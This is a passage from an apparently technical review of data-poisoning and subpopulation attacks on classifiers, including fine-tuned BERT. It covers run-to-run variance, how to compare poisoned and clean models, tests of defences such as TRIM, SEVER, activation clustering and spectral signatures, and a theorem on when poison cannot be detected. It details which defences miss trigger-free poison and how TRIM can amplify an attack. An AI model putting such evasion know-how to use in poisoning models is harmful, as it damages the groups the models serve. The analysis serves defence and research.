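A class's accuracy can vary between runs because the models really differ in how well they recognise it, or because the test set is too small to measure it precisely. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) separated these explanations for overall accuracy by training a CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. But when Jordan split the test images in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points, so their advantage was almost entirely luck.

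Jordan explains this with nearly independent errors. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. If a mistake on one image says nothing about mistakes on the others, the variance of accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

For the 60,000 runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 pp, and the actual figure was 0.149 pp. The formula for the standard error of a single accuracy gives 0.23 pp, which is too high for differences between runs because an image that every run classifies correctly adds nothing to the variation.

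For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a formula that estimates the variance in accuracy between runs without repeated training. The variance is approximately the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. A model with 10% error on 1,000 test examples would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp between runs. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

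If errors are independent, accuracy on the average class should vary about 10 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about 3.2 times as much on CIFAR-10. Zhuang and colleagues' figures of 23 and 4 are higher, but they are for the most variable class and come from only ten runs. Much of the variation in clean models therefore probably comes from small test sets. Some of it could still be real, since Jordan's split test wouldn't detect a gain on cats that cancels a loss on dogs.

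Some exceptions matter for poisoning. When Jordan fine-tuned a large version of BERT 1,000 times, accuracy varied by 2.24 pp, almost all of it from real differences between the models. Real variation was also higher on test images unlike the training data. For ImageNet, it was 0.03 pp on ordinary photographs and 0.26 pp on sketches. Rare groups may resemble the sketches, because the model has seen few examples like them.

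Accuracy on one class can vary between clean models by about as much as ANP's 52 pp loss. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained a network 16 times on CIFAR-100 with fixed seeds. Overall accuracy stayed between 77.3% and 80.2%, but accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, a spread of 52.4 pp.

This probably doesn't undermine the repair result. Accuracies of 38.1% and 90.5% match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21, whereas the 100 camels in the standard test set could only give whole percentages. With only 21 images, a spread that large would not be surprising for the most variable of 100 classes. Still, this spread shows how misleading a single pair of runs can be. Pham and colleagues surveyed 225 papers that trained deep learning systems and found that only 19.5% used several identical runs.

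### How to compare models class by class

A sound experiment starts with a clear choice of reference model. To measure the harm from poisoning, researchers should compare poisoned models with clean ones. To find out how much of a repair's harm depends on the backdoor, they can repair unpoisoned twins, as Xu and colleagues did for overall accuracy, and calculate for each class

(repaired poisoned − poisoned) − (repaired clean − clean).

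Clean and poisoned models each need several training runs, and three are usually too few. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares two versions of an image classifier over three seeds. Their average accuracies differed by only 0.03 pp, but even for overall accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.79 to +1.72 pp. With ten clean and ten poisoned runs on CIFAR-100, the variation Zhuang and colleagues measured implies a standard error of about 1.1 pp for the difference in accuracy on an average class.

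Giving a clean and a poisoned run the same seed does little to separate damage from chance, because even a tiny change early in training leads to a different model. Testing both models on the same images helps, because a paired test can then count the images that changed from right to wrong and those that changed from wrong to right. Suppose that in a class of 100 images, 15 became wrong and 5 became right, so accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

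That would be reasonable evidence for a class chosen in advance, such as the target class, but poor evidence for the worst of 100 classes, because about four would show such a split by chance. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of classes. With 20 changed predictions, at least 18 would then have to be in the same direction, a loss of 16 pp.

Another way to avoid this problem is to find the worst class on half of the test images and measure its accuracy loss on the other half. The same split would help with subpopulation attacks, where researchers often report the groups that suffered most. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked clusters made with another network's features, the five worst lost about 16 pp however much poison the attack used. If those clusters had about 48 test images each and a fifth of the predictions changed, chance alone would give the worst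 five of 100 an average loss of 13 pp. Chance may therefore explain much of the result. But it would also make the single worst cluster lose clearly more than the ten worst, and those losses were nearly equal.

Researchers should also test precision, which can reveal an effect too small to see in any class's accuracy. In the earlier invented clean-label case, nine classes each lost 10 images out of 1,000 to the target class, and a loss of 1 pp in one class could easily be chance. But the number of images wrongly assigned to the target class rose from 50 to 140, and chance would typically change it by no more than about 14.

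A model's scores can shift before its answers change. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) compares the distributions of scores from models trained with different seeds. The same kind of test could compare clean and poisoned models on a single class.

### Tests of existing defences

A sound comparison can show that a group has been harmed, but a defender would prefer to find the poison before using the model. Jagielski and colleagues tested four existing defences against their subpopulation attacks.

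TRIM trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss, trains again on the rest, and repeats until the selection stops changing. SEVER works similarly but discards examples with unusual gradients. Jagielski and colleagues gave both methods the exact number of poisoned examples to remove, which a real defender wouldn't know.

The table gives target damage, in percentage points, on the four groups of faces in UTKFace with the most damage at each poisoning rate α, so the groups may differ between rows. Each cell lists the damage with no defence, with TRIM and with SEVER.

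| α | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 / 1 / −2 | 12 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 3 / 8 | 12 / −7 / −1 | 13.0 / 2.3 / 4.5 |
| 1 | 26 / 16 / 21 | 18 / 18 / 10 | 18 / 15 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 4 | 19.0 / 13.8 / 9.3 |
| 2 | 48 / −2 / 17 | 31 / 6 / 17 | 29 / 19 / 18 | 24 / 26 / 18 | 33.0 / 12.3 / 17.5 |

Jagielski and colleagues emphasise the inconsistency, and neither method is reliable, but on average both reduced the damage at every poisoning rate. Some of that reduction may be due to chance, because the groups were chosen for the table for doing badly in the undefended run and would probably have done somewhat better in any second run. The groups are also small, with about 40 test faces in each, so the rise from 24 to 26 pp for the last group is roughly one face.

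TRIM did worse on film reviews. At α = 2, it didn't reduce the damage when only the last part of BERT was trained, and reduced it by about 8% when the whole model was trained.

TRIM can also make an attack worse. Jagielski and colleagues show this with three artificial groups of 20 examples each, adding 30 poisoned examples to one group. Wrong labels then outnumber correct ones in that group, so the model learns the wrong label and the correctly labelled examples have the highest loss. TRIM removes these first, which leaves the next model with an even higher proportion of wrong labels in that group.

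The other two defences look for the traces that backdoors leave in a network's features. Activation clustering sorts training examples into clusters by their features and removes suspicious clusters. Spectral signatures looks for examples that stand out along the main direction in which the features vary. The table shows one attacked group per data set.

| Data set and defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage, before → after | Collateral damage |
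|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 → 18.8 pp | 3.8 pp |
| UTKFace, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 → 29.0 pp | 1.5 pp |
| IMDB, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 → 47.7 pp | 1.3 pp |
| IMDB, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 → 51.7 pp | 0.6 pp |

Removing 15% of the data at random would remove about 15% of the poison, so spectral signatures did no better than guessing on the film reviews. This makes sense because the poisoned reviews are ordinary reviews with the wrong label and share no trigger.

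Activation clustering found all of the roughly 40 poisoned faces, but it removed about 1,800 images to do so. The group still had 18.8 percentage points of damage with no poison left in the data. That damage must come from the loss of clean images or from chance, so finding every poisoned example is not enough if the defence also discards too many clean ones.

### When no algorithm can find the poison

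The earlier result that models relying on local rules can't resist a subpopulation attack comes from Jagielski and colleagues' Theorem 7.1. It covers data made up of k separate subpopulations. The learner has access to each example's subpopulation and gives each subpopulation one of two labels. A learner is "locally dependent" if it chooses a subpopulation's label using only that subpopulation's training labels.

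The theorem states that, for any training set of n examples, an attacker needs at most n/k poisoned examples to make every locally dependent learner that minimises training errors less than 50% likely to return its original classifier.

The proof has three steps:

1. The smallest subpopulation has at most n/k training examples, because k subpopulations share n examples.
2. The attacker copies each of these examples and gives the copy the opposite label.
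3. The same poisoned data would result if the original labels had been the opposite ones and the attacker had flipped those, so the learner can't know which of the two cases is true.

The proof does not account for a tie. Adding only copies with flipped labels leaves equal numbers of both labels, so a learner that breaks ties at random would keep the original answer half the time, and one with a fixed rule might always keep it. One more poisoned example breaks the tie, so the theorem holds for practical purposes, but the attack may need n/k + 1 examples.

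How worrying this is depends on k. With five subpopulations, n/k is a fifth of the data, which few attackers could add. With 100 it is 1%. The attack can be much smaller if the subpopulations are unequal. If the smallest makes up a share α of the population, Jagielski and colleagues show that fewer than 2αn examples are enough with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−αn/2). (The exponent seems slightly too favourable to the attacker, since the usual form of the bound they use has a 3 in place of the 2. In the earlier case of 20 poisoned examples, that lowers the guarantee from 99.3% to 96.4%.)

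Real networks only partly meet the assumptions, because their subpopulations overlap. The theorem also covers only defences that have no outside information about which labels are correct.

### Checking against trusted examples

Jagielski and colleagues suggest getting around this problem by testing the model on a varied and carefully annotated validation set. If people have checked the labels, the defender can use them to tell which of the two cases in the proof is true. The defender only has to find the group on which the model now fails, not the poison.

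The validation set needs enough members of that group. If a model's accuracy on a group falls from 90% to 60%, about 30 trusted examples are enough to notice, because the standard error at 90% is 5.5 percentage points. For a fall from 90% to 80%, 30 examples are too few, especially if the defender is checking 100 groups. A random sample would need about 3,000 examples to include 30 from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and 30,000 for a group that makes up 0.1%. Collecting examples specifically from small groups takes fewer examples, but as Jagielski and colleagues note, the defender has to know which groups might be attacked.

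The labels also have to come from a source the attacker can't reach. If the owner sets aside part of the collected data, the validation set will contain the same kind of wrong labels as the training set, and the poisoned model will appear to do well on them. Even a perfect validation set wouldn't reveal a backdoor that harms a group only when a trigger is present.

### Searching for groups nobody has named

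Slice discovery tries to find failing groups without a list of them. A slice is a set of similar examples, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average loss exceeds the overall average by at least some amount ε:

E[loss | slice] > E[loss] + ε.

The examples should also be similar enough for a person to see what they share. The paper uses separate validation data because deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly. Separate data matters even more after poisoning, because a model that has learned the wrong labels appears to make few errors on the poisoned examples.

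Early methods grouped the model's failures by their features, then asked people or a captioning program to describe each group. *HiBug2* (2025) cites three studies which found that these groups often had no clear theme. Its own method generates visual attributes first and then groups the images by them, so every group has a description. This could find a group such as green cars if colour is among the attributes. A cluster that is distinct in the network's features but has no obvious description, like some of those that Jagielski and colleagues attacked, would be harder to find.

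A person can also guide the search by confirming whether selected examples belong to a failing group, as in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025). In tests on toxic comments, this method improved on a baseline while using as few as 2% of the group labels.

A search through many slices will also find some that look bad by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 100 random groups of 50 images, the worst group will usually have a measured accuracy below 80%. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that methods with sharp group boundaries are sensitive to such fluctuations. It tests whether errors increase steadily as images match a description more closely, a pattern that random noise is less likely to produce. Confirming a suspected slice on fresh data would be a further safeguard.

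Larger slices may also hide damage to small groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares several methods, including GEORGE, and for most of them chooses a number of slices between 2 and 20. The CIFAR-10 clusters that Jagielski and colleagues damaged most each made up about 0.7% of the data. If one of them fell entirely within a slice containing 5% of the data, its 62 pp loss would raise the slice's error by about 9 pp. In a slice containing half the data, the rise would be less than 1 pp.

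*CB-SLICE* measures success partly by counting how many of the ten examples that best fit a discovered slice belong to a real failing group. A high score means the method has found the right kind of example, which may be all an investigator needs. A slice can score high and still miss most of the group, so *CB-SLICE* measures coverage separately.

Clean models also do badly on some groups, such as blond men in CelebA, so a failing slice doesn't show that anyone attacked it. To tell the difference, an owner would need to compare the slice's accuracy with that of several models trained on trusted data, or with that of a version of the model from before the suspect data arrived. A search for high error, like worst-group accuracy, would miss a group that has only fallen from above average to average.
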